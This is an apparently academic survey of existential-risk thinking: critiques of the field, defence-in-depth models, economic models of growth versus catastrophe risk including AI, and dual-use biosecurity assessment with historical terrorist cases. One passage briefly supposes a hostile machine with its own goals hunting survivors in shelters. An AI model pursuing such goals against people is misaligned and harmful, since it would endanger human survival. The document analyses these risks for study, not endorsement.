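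Neither kind of risk has a detailed causal explanation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticises discussions of extinction from AI as mostly vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how present systems could threaten humanity. The criticism applies at least as much to accumulative risk. It is easy to see how propaganda could weaken a government, but much harder to explain how weak governments could lead to an irreversible collapse.

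### "Democratising Risk"

Research on existential risk long concentrated on hazards rather than vulnerability. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) blame this partly on what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in the field's most influential works, including those of Bostrom and Ord. This approach combines transhumanism with two ethical theories. Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, so creating additional happy people counts as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-term future. Cremer and Kemp describe the combination as an ideal type and accept that many writers hold only part of it.

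Cremer and Kemp object that few people share these values. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would also have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance. Many people would reject putting that outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular theory may still be true, but they worry that a small and unusually wealthy group is choosing which risks everyone else should run. Whether slowing down technology seems dangerous or sensible depends on whether one hopes for a posthuman future.

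They also criticize the approach for technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a path nobody can really alter. A determinist sees little point in trying to stop a dangerous invention and concentrates on preparing for it. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, and a 1976 treaty banning hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

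This refutes the claim that states can never give up a military technology. It is weaker evidence about technologies that promise a decisive advantage, because controlling the weather probably did not promise one. The atomic negotiations of 1946 went much worse. The charge also does not fit Bostrom perfectly, since he favours restricting some research. But Cremer and Kemp are right that he and Ord treat a general halt to technology as a disaster, so they give it little attention as an option.

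Cremer and Kemp's criticism of simple threat models is closest to the rest of this view. Many books on existential risk list a few hazards and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. Suppose governments cooled the planet by continually spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might seem fairly safe by itself. But if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the original disaster. Assessing each hazard separately would miss this combination.

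They add that asking what could kill everyone favours speculative dangers, because nobody can yet rule out the scenarios in which they would do so. They think this helps explain why the field ranks artificial intelligence above climate change, for which there is far more data. The warning about relying on stories is reasonable, but a lack of data is not evidence of safety, and an assessor who waited for a record of disasters would always find out too late.

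Their last major objection concerns expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom's case for giving priority to existential risk relies on it, but a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The probability that he is telling the truth is tiny, but handing over the wallet may still have the higher expected value.

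Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives raises a less fanciful version of the problem. He values a tiny reduction in risk at 100 million lives. A reduction ten thousand times smaller would be worth only 10,000 lives. The comparison is only illustrative, but no available evidence could show which of the two reductions a research project had achieved, so the project's ranking would depend almost entirely on a guess.

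Cremer and Kemp want researchers to assess how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals to reduce risk before anyone adopts them. They share Hobson and Corry's fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, and see democratic approval as a safeguard. In support, they cite research finding that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that climate assemblies have recommended ambitious policies.

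None of that evidence concerns technologies that do not exist yet. A citizens' assembly in one country also has no authority over a laboratory or an army in another, so the proposal does not help states coordinate. It would be more useful for decisions that one government can make alone, such as whether to fund a risky line of research.

### Defence in depth

The division between research on hazards and research on vulnerability is less sharp than Cremer and Kemp suggest. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), worked at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, and they organise the subject around the defences that a disaster would have to overcome. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global one. Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe, in good enough condition, for humanity to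 recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global.

For an illustrative risk with *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.05, the probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes when one layer improves and the others stay the same.

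| Layer | Chance that it fails | Extinction risk if that chance halves | Extinction risk if that chance falls by 4 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Response | 20% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Resilience | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

Halving any of the three chances halves the total, whichever layer is weakest. By contrast, a cut of four percentage points does the most good where the chance of failure is already smallest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three chances people can halve most cheaply. A chance close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that caused a catastrophe would almost certainly cause a global one, so money spent on the response layer would achieve little. Deflecting the asteroid or securing the food supply would be better.

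The cheapest improvements in any layer eventually run out, and another layer then offers better value. A large budget should therefore cover all three layers, although a small one may be best spent on a single layer.

The best choice also depends on which outcome people want to avoid. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g*, or 2 per cent, which is 20 times the chance of extinction. Better prevention or response would reduce both chances. Stocking remote shelters might halve the chance of extinction but would leave the chance of a global catastrophe unchanged.

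The formula treats one risk at a time and assumes that improving one layer does not affect the others. In practice the layers interact. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the infection but also delay research on a treatment. A long war or a breakdown in global governance could weaken every layer at once. If a war doubled each of the three chances in the example, the probability of extinction would rise eightfold to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008, even though the war itself could not kill everyone.

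Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and illustrate them with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced airlines to divert planes to Tenerife, and the congestion meant that aircraft had to taxi along the runway that others were using for take-off. An investigator who looked only for the immediate cause would have missed the attack, which had disabled the usual precaution of keeping taxiing aircraft off a runway in use.

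### Collapse and extinction

Critics can reply that this view explains how civilisation might collapse better than how humanity might die out. Past societies collapsed without endangering the species. A failure of power and food supplies could kill billions of people, but those who depend least on them would be harmed least. People live almost everywhere on Earth, and some are isolated for months at a time or have several years of stored food.

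A permanent collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe, even with survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers, followed by a disaster that kills everyone left, though an advanced society could easily have avoided it. History may be a poor guide to whether civilisation would recover, because earlier collapses were local and other societies carried on, whereas most of the world now belongs to a single economy. Survivors would have trouble industrialising again because people have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, but they would inherit books, tools and a great deal of refined metal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard how likely a permanent loss is as an open question, and much of the case for treating fragility as an existential risk depends on the answer.

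Research on vulnerability produces few probabilities, which is a further complaint against it, but some useful comparisons do not require them. Halving the chance that a pandemic spreads halves the risk of extinction from it, whether that risk began at one in a hundred or one in a million. Officials can also identify many weaknesses now, for example by counting grain reserves and spare transformers, without knowing which disaster will make them necessary. The same reserves help in ordinary emergencies. But anyone choosing between spending on pandemics and spending on asteroids still needs some idea of how likely each is.

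Resilience is also least reliable against an attacker that is deliberately trying to leave no survivors. Unlike a famine, a hostile army or a machine with its own goals might search for people in shelters, and it could plan for their defences in advance. Assessors of such dangers have to study the attacker's abilities as well as society's weaknesses.

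## The view that technological progress lowers the risk

Vaccines, early-warning systems and most other protections against disaster are inventions, and poor societies can afford few of them. Some writers conclude that the best general defence against catastrophe is to gain more knowledge and wealth quickly. They accept that inventions can be dangerous, but argue that a society that stops inventing keeps its existing dangers and gains no better tools for dealing with them.

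### Problems and knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives the philosophical version of this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* quotes the book's opening maxim, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. No physical law prevents people from curing a disease or deflecting an asteroid, so if they fail, it is because they did not learn how in time.

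Deutsch argues against slowing technological progress because nobody can foresee what people will discover or what problems they will face. A society therefore cannot prepare specifically for every danger, so it has to become better at solving problems in general. If people had stopped developing technology in 1900, for example, they would have avoided nuclear weapons, but they would also have no antibiotics and no way to sequence a new virus.

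The maxim implies that a solution exists, but not that anyone will find it soon enough. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, people could destroy cities long before anyone developed a defence. Natural disasters also add little to the case for faster progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about 0.01 per cent per century. Better protection against asteroids and volcanoes could not make up for even a small increase in the risk from human inventions, so the case has to rest mainly on dangers that people have already created.

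### An answer to Bostrom's urn

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) makes this kind of argument against Bostrom. He summarises Enlightenment values as political liberty, technological progress and the belief that liberty produces progress. Bostrom's hypothesis seems to threaten these values, because progress might lead to a black ball and liberty limits what the police can do about it. Tabarrok replies that the values could survive even if the hypothesis is true. He argues that wide and fast progress can make a black ball less likely, and that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. In the comments on the piece, he conceded that Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on surveillance, but still thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

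Broad technological progress helps if some of the white balls are antidotes. Suppose an urn contains one black ball and *n* antidotes, any one of which would make the black ball harmless if people drew it first. If the order is random, the black ball comes before all the antidotes with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is one half with one antidote and one fifth with four.

Faster progress alone makes no difference in this example. People who draw twice as quickly get the same balls in the same order, unless they can also change the order in which technologies are invented. Without that control, speed helps only if waiting is dangerous.

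### State risk and transition risk

The danger of waiting depends on the kind of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, such as having thousands of nuclear missiles ready to launch. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from passing through a particular change, however long it takes, such as switching on the first machine of a new and poorly understood kind. A society can reduce state risk by leaving the dangerous condition sooner, but reaching a dangerous change sooner does not make it safer.

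The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner start with a model that contains only state risk. Each level of technology *A* has its own hazard rate δ(*A*). Cumulative risk *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is

*S* = e^(−*X*).

This probability is above zero only if *X* is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough. *X* can also be added up by level of technology instead of by year:

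*X* = the sum, over all levels, of (hazard rate at that level) × (time spent there).

If all technology advances faster, humanity spends less time at each level of technology, while the yearly risk at each level stays the same. Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent for 50 years, then 0.4 per cent for another 50, and is safe afterwards. The yearly risks add up to 0.25, which gives a 78 per cent chance of survival. At twice the speed, each period lasts 25 years, so the total falls to 0.125 and the chance of survival rises to 88 per cent.

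In this model, an acceleration can lower the total risk or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. People living through this acceleration might think it reckless because they would reach the more dangerous stage 25 years early. But they would have reached that stage anyway, and they also leave it sooner. If no safe stage ever comes, catastrophe is certain at either speed, so the total risk is unchanged.

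Permanent stagnation is the worst policy in the model, because the hazard rate never falls and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, however, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years, so someone who cares mostly about the next few generations might reasonably choose stagnation over a more dangerous path.

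### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far the model includes no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Aschenbrenner gave one in an earlier version of the paper, arguing that richer people have more to lose and so buy more safety. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes his point that faster growth makes this shift happen sooner. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, he summed up his conclusion as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

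The 2024 version treats *A* as the most that society could consume. A planner decides what share *x* to consume and gives up the rest to reduce risk, so consumption is *C* = *A* × *x*. The sacrifice includes bans on dangerous methods of production as well as spending on measures such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *k* sets the overall scale. A positive α means that technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same. Because β is larger than α, society can reduce the risk by keeping consumption level and devoting everything it gains from growth to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is above 1, so that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the last.

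The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, which economists measure with a number usually written γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being approaches a ceiling.

Once safety measures are worth their cost, the planner keeps the benefit of a little more consumption equal to the expected loss from the extra risk:

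*C*^(1−γ) = β × δ × *V*,

where *V* is the value of civilisation's future, with later years discounted. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while *V* levels off. The hazard rate must therefore fall. If γ is 1.5 and *V* has levelled off, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard rate that the planner will accept.

People in a poor society need extra consumption more urgently than people in a rich one and have a less valuable future to protect, so the planner adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive and spends nothing on safety. The hazard rate rises until safety becomes worth paying for, and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

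They illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in about 1949. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, and γ is 1.5. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent.

With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers (α is 1 and β is 2), the long-run formulas imply that the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 per cent a year. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, and the risk takes over a thousand years to fall to 0.1 per cent per century. Even if the model is right, the dangerous period is much longer than the short one Thorstad thinks is necessary to give survival astronomical value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so neither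 the 65 per cent nor the slow decline is a forecast.

Faster progress also has only a modest benefit in the simulation. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technological growth raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

### What the result depends on

The conclusion that faster growth reduces total risk rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
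|---|---|
| All technologies speed up together | Bringing only the dangerous ones forward could raise the risk |
| The danger comes from having technologies, not from developing them | Faster development could raise or lower the risk |
| Growth can pay for safety (β is above α) | Catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero |
| Extra consumption loses value quickly (γ is above 1) | The hazard rate falls too slowly, or not at all, and catastrophe is certain |
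| Growth continues fast enough | The hazard rate does not fall fast enough for lasting survival |
| Policy responds sensibly to the danger | Faster growth could raise the risk |

Thorstad's criticism that consumption does not drive the risk applied to an earlier version of the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that the hazard rate in that version depended on consumption and a stock of "safety goods". In the 2024 version, technology itself can raise the risk, so advances in biology can make the world more dangerous even if consumption does not rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. Even in the original *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a great deal of risk and the returns to research diminish quickly.

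The assumption that policy will be sensible is the hardest to defend. The model has one planner for the whole world, but in reality there are about two hundred governments and many competing companies. As a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out, a country that fears conquest may spend heavily on dangerous weapons however rich it is. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that the risk from advanced AI depends partly on market structure and institutions, because these affect how developers balance speed against safety.

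Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that catastrophe can become certain if policy does not respond to technological growth. In their example the hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* falls on a fixed schedule, in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)^2 after *t* years. Cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than (1 + *t*), but catastrophe becomes certain under the same safety policy if technology grows faster.

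Toby Ord put spending specifically on reducing existential risk at only about $100 million a year in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending on smaller disasters that also helps against the largest ones. There is some evidence that richer societies shift towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests the sharp rise in spending on alternative energy research as an example. This may not apply to weapons, because a country can sell the solar panels it develops but may only weaken itself by giving up a weapon.

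Some of the paper's admirers go further than it does. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. *Strategy* (2026), in the business newsletter 2PM, tells executives that people outrun risk rather than eliminate it by waiting. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

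### How much risk to accept for growth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk a society should accept in exchange for growth, rather than how to minimise the risk. His 2016 work includes a "Russian roulette" model, in which every new technology carries a small chance of killing everyone. If γ is above 1, a planner eventually stops developing technology because further consumption is no longer worth the risk. In a more elaborate model, inventors can work on safety or on ordinary goods, and a richer society moves more of them into safety. Growth is not harmful in that model, but it competes with safety for inventors.

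*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies the trade-off to artificial intelligence. In an illustrative calculation, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI, then stops and keeps the income it has reached. A year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's consumption.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of current consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. The value of a year of life, measured this way, rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption.

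| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today's | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The first society accepts a one in three chance of extinction, while the third stops in less than three years. They face the same technology and danger, and differ only in how much they value becoming richer. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the threshold would fall from 10 years' consumption to 5. Life is already worth six, so none of the three would use AI at all.

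Even unlimited wealth may not justify much risk. If γ is 2, well-being in this example would rise from 6 units to at most 7, so society should accept no more than a one in seven chance of losing everything. If γ is 1, well-being can rise without limit, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because the benefit and the possible loss are then both years of life. If AI doubled lifespans without raising incomes, for example, people who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying immediately. Someone who also counted future generations would accept only a much smaller risk, since extinction would prevent those people from living.

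In both Jones's Russian roulette model and his AI model, the speed of technological progress does not affect the total risk. Each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk whether it takes a year or a decade. A society can therefore lower the risk by stopping at a lower level of technology, but not by taking longer to reach the same level.

### Whether progress brings the end forward

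Ord questions whether faster progress is good, even when it makes life better every year. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows how good things are at each moment. He sets out his objection in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which considers what would happen if all kinds of progress moved forward by a year and stayed a year ahead.

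Whether advancing progress adds value depends on what ends human history. Suppose that history lasts five periods whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If an outside event such as the death of the sun fixes the end date, moving progress forward by one period gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If instead humanity destroys itself soon after reaching level 5, the advance also brings the end forward. Humanity then gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, because it skips the first period without gaining a later one.

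Ord's argument is compatible with the state-risk model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord counts everything that happens before the end. If catastrophe is inevitable, faster progress leaves its probability at 100 per cent but may bring it sooner, giving people less time to live.

Ord thinks economists have often missed this problem because many of their models assume that progress continues forever. Other models discount the distant future so heavily that a loss at the end hardly counts. Two centuries of rising living standards are good evidence that progress improves lives, but they provide little evidence about whether it will also shorten humanity's future.

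Ord objects to treating faster progress as good without asking how humanity might end. He does not conclude that progress is bad, and he declines to say which ending is more likely. He also allows that progress may be better than stagnation, even if it eventually destroys humanity.

### When haste backfires

Real technologies can bring both state and transition risk. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity is in a condition that carries a 0.5 per cent risk each year. It stays there for 100 years and then passes through a transition with a 10 per cent risk, after which it is safe. The chance of survival is

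0.995^100 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55.

If humanity moves twice as fast, it spends only 50 years in the dangerous condition. But if haste also raises the transition risk to 30 per cent, the chance of survival is

0.995^50 × 0.70 ≈ 0.55.

The gain and the loss almost exactly cancel. The table shows the same calculation for a safer and a more dangerous starting condition. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly risk before the transition | 100 years, 10% transition risk | 50 years, 10% transition risk | 50 years, 30% transition risk |
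|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.5% | 54.5% | 70.0% | 54.5% |
| 2% | 11.9% | 32.8% | 25.5% |

Whether speed helps depends on which kind of risk dominates. In the bottom row, staying put is so dangerous that hurrying more than doubles humanity's chance of survival, even though it makes the transition much riskier. In the top row, waiting adds little risk, and hurrying lowers the chance of survival from about 86 per cent to 68. People who agree about every danger on the list can therefore disagree about speed if they differ on how dangerous the present is.

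Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by letting the hazard rate depend on how fast technology advances. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, where ζ measures how dangerous it is to do many new things at once. It also halves the time humanity takes to complete the change, so the total transition risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore reduces the total if ζ is below 1, increases it if ζ is above 1, and makes no difference if ζ is 1, as in Jones's models. The rise from 10 to 30 per cent in the example corresponds to a ζ of about 2.8.

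Good policy can make faster progress safer, because a planner who sees more danger takes more precautions. This works best when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for instance, protects against an accident at any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit, and that faster progress could raise or lower transition risk even when policy is optimal.

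In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In the worked case, a ζ of 2.8 makes the best speed about 1.4 times the original, which gives a 58 per cent chance of survival. Moving faster than that adds more transition risk than it removes in state risk.

All these calculations treat the effect of haste as given, but that effect depends on how people would otherwise use the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows this with a model of AI development. Slowing down adds months of state risk, and it lowers the transition risk only if developers use the extra time to learn how to make their systems safer. In one scenario, which takes its estimates from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.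 A policy that starts with safety research reduces this to 8 per cent, even if that research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on risk and delay. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

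## How many people could and would misuse a dangerous technology

All five views depend partly on how many people could use a new technology to kill on a large scale, and how many of them would. A black ball that only a dozen laboratories can handle is far less dangerous than one that any biology student can use, and a society needs less protection from either if almost nobody wants to do harm. Specialists usually approach the problem through dual-use analysis, in which they work out who could misuse a technology that has legitimate uses, how difficult that would be and how much damage it could do. They then compare technologies so that governments know which to deal with first.

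### Two ways to rate a technology

The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker set out one such procedure in his last book, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), which Michael Moodie reviews in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Tucker thought that older assessments focused too much on materials and equipment. That focus suits nuclear weapons, which need scarce fuel and large plants, better than biological weapons, because much of what a biological weapon-maker needs is knowledge. Biological materials also have many legitimate uses, and government, academic and commercial laboratories in many countries create and store them, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*.

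In Tucker's framework, analysts first monitor new technologies and rate the risk of each one as high, medium or low on four points: how accessible it is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do, and how soon that could happen. They also rate how governable it is, which depends on its maturity, how many scientific disciplines it combines, whether it is mainly hardware or information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread between countries. Finally, they choose a package of measures, which can include laws, professional guidelines and informal arrangements.

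Tucker's contributors applied this to 14 technologies. Only chemical microprocessing devices, which are miniature systems for making chemicals very precisely, scored high on both risk and governability, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak gave them top priority. Five others came next, including the synthesis of viral genomes. A technology that is just as dangerous but almost impossible to control would rank lower. This ranking makes sense for an official deciding where effort will do the most good, but a technology that ranks low may still be high-risk.

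The US National Academies published a different procedure in 2018, after the Department of Defense asked for help in assessing synthetic biology. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024) describes its four factors: the usability of the technology, its usability as a weapon, the requirements of actors, and the potential for mitigation. The committee applied these factors to capabilities rather than technologies (Denton, 2018, *NASEM Report*). For example, it rated the ability to re-create a known virus, to which many tools might contribute, but not a particular gene-editing tool.

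| | Tucker (2012) | National Academies (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts rate | A technology | A capability |
| Who could use it | Accessibility and ease of misuse | Usability of the technology; expertise and resources that actors need |
| Harm | Magnitude of potential harm | Usability as a weapon |
| Timing | Imminence of misuse | What is possible now, and which bottlenecks stand in the way |
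| Control | How governable the technology is | Whether anyone could prevent, deter, trace or limit an attack |
| Intent to do harm | Presumed | Not one of the four factors |
| Result | A list of priorities for governance | A relative ranking of concern |

Identifying bottlenecks lets an analyst update one rating in the National Academies' ranking without starting again. In 2018 the committee's highest concerns included the possibility that someone could engineer gut microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body. It saw limited understanding of these microbes as the main obstacle. DiEuliis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original report, find that medical research has since removed several obstacles. But existing microbial treatments wear off within about two weeks and need large, repeated doses, so a weapon could still be impractical.

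Both procedures rely on judgement. Moodie doubts that another group of equally qualified experts would have reached all of Tucker's conclusions. The National Academies' committee left out benefits and accidents, which it considered outside its task. DiEuliis and colleagues regard the omission of benefits as a general weakness of such frameworks, because looking only at a technology's dangers isn't enough to decide whether to restrict it.

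Moodie's most important objection is that Tucker presumed some people would want to misuse each technology. Tucker did so because he thought any estimate of their motives would be speculation. Yet a case study in his own book is evidence that misuse is not automatic. An insecticide called Amiton became the basis for a nerve agent only because a network of government and industrial scientists worked to turn it into one. Presuming intent is a serious gap when estimating how likely an attack is, though it does little damage when comparing technologies that would attract the same people.

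### Access, intent and success

A simple model shows what those ratings leave out:

expected successes a year = *N* × *s* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of people with access to the technology, *s* is the share of them who try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the three numbers stay constant, the chance of at least one success in *T* years is

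1 − e^(−*NspT*).

Suppose that a million people have access, one in a million of them tries each year, and 10 per cent of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is one per decade, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one in that time. If only ten thousand people have access, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The table shows the results for different shares of people who try. All the figures are illustrative.

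| Share who try each year | Chance of a success in ten years, 10,000 people with access | Chance of a success in ten years, 1 million people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

The share who try is the least known of the three inputs. Analysts can estimate access by counting laboratories, graduates and equipment sales, and they can test parts of the chance of success by watching people attempt harmless versions of the work. They have no similar way to find a handful of would-be mass murderers among millions of people. Bostrom guesses that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million, but that is the share of people who would destroy civilisation, not the number of attempts per year. Nobody can say with confidence which row of the table describes the real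 world, and moving down one row changes the risk as much as a tenfold change in access would.

The three inputs also affect one another. A group that wants to kill large numbers of people can recruit a scientist, so some people who lack access at first will gain it. But people who spend years training in a laboratory may be less likely than average to want a massacre, and employers can screen them. Multiplying the number of people with access by the average share of people who want a massacre could therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

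### Groups and individuals who wanted mass death

The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war. It had about ten thousand members in Japan, a great deal of money and a number of trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but killed no one. Its attacks with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, killed about 20 people in total, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The subway attack injured thousands more, but the sect had wanted to kill far more people and had the money to try.

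Al-Qaeda also wanted such weapons. Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and the group recruited people with scientific training and began work on anthrax in Afghanistan. The American invasion of 2001 interrupted the project, and there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon. Because the project ended early, it is weaker evidence than Aum's of what a determined group can achieve, but it does show that Aum was not the only group that wanted mass casualties.

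Both groups had strong motives but limited competence. Other attackers have had more competence but weaker motives. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the sender had access and skill that Aum lacked, but apparently no wish to kill on a vast scale.

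That case also shows why a list of hostile states and terrorist groups is incomplete. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* includes companies and individuals among those who could cause harm with biology or computing, and notes that the categories overlap when a government pays a private facility to do biodefence research.

A few scholars have studied people who wanted to destroy humanity. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes several motives, including apocalyptic religion, a radical environmentalism that regards people as a plague, a moral conviction that ending life would end suffering, and private hatred of the world. There are real examples of most of these. Eric Harris, one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to wipe out mankind. The large bombs he and his accomplice planted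 in the cafeteria failed to explode. Such writings show that the motive exists but not how common it is, because researchers usually read them only after an attack. Many people who write such things never act.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude that terrorists' ambition to cause existential harm has always far exceeded their capability. They consider it extremely unlikely that terrorism will cause an existential catastrophe in the near or medium term. A direct attack would require extraordinary skill, while a less skilled group could do existential harm only in special circumstances, for example by sabotaging a defence against some other disaster.

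The record supports their judgement about the past. It gives much weaker support for low estimates of *p* in the future, because Aum failed at problems that better tools or one better scientist might have solved. There are also very few cases, and groups that gave up early may have left no trace. The record does suggest that the share of people who try is above zero and that their lack of competence has been the main protection so far. A technology that made competence unnecessary would remove that protection, even if no more people wanted to cause harm.

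### Whether AI gives novices the skill

Experts expect access to widen. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a multi-round survey of specialists from 2026, the panel named easier access as one of three main drivers of the risk from engineered biological weapons, along with rapid scientific advances and falling costs. The panel also pointed to "de-skilling", in which tasks that once took long training become routine. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* describes capabilities moving from elite facilities into commercial services and university laboratories. Almost all the people who gain access this way want it for good reasons, so *s* may fall as *N* rises.

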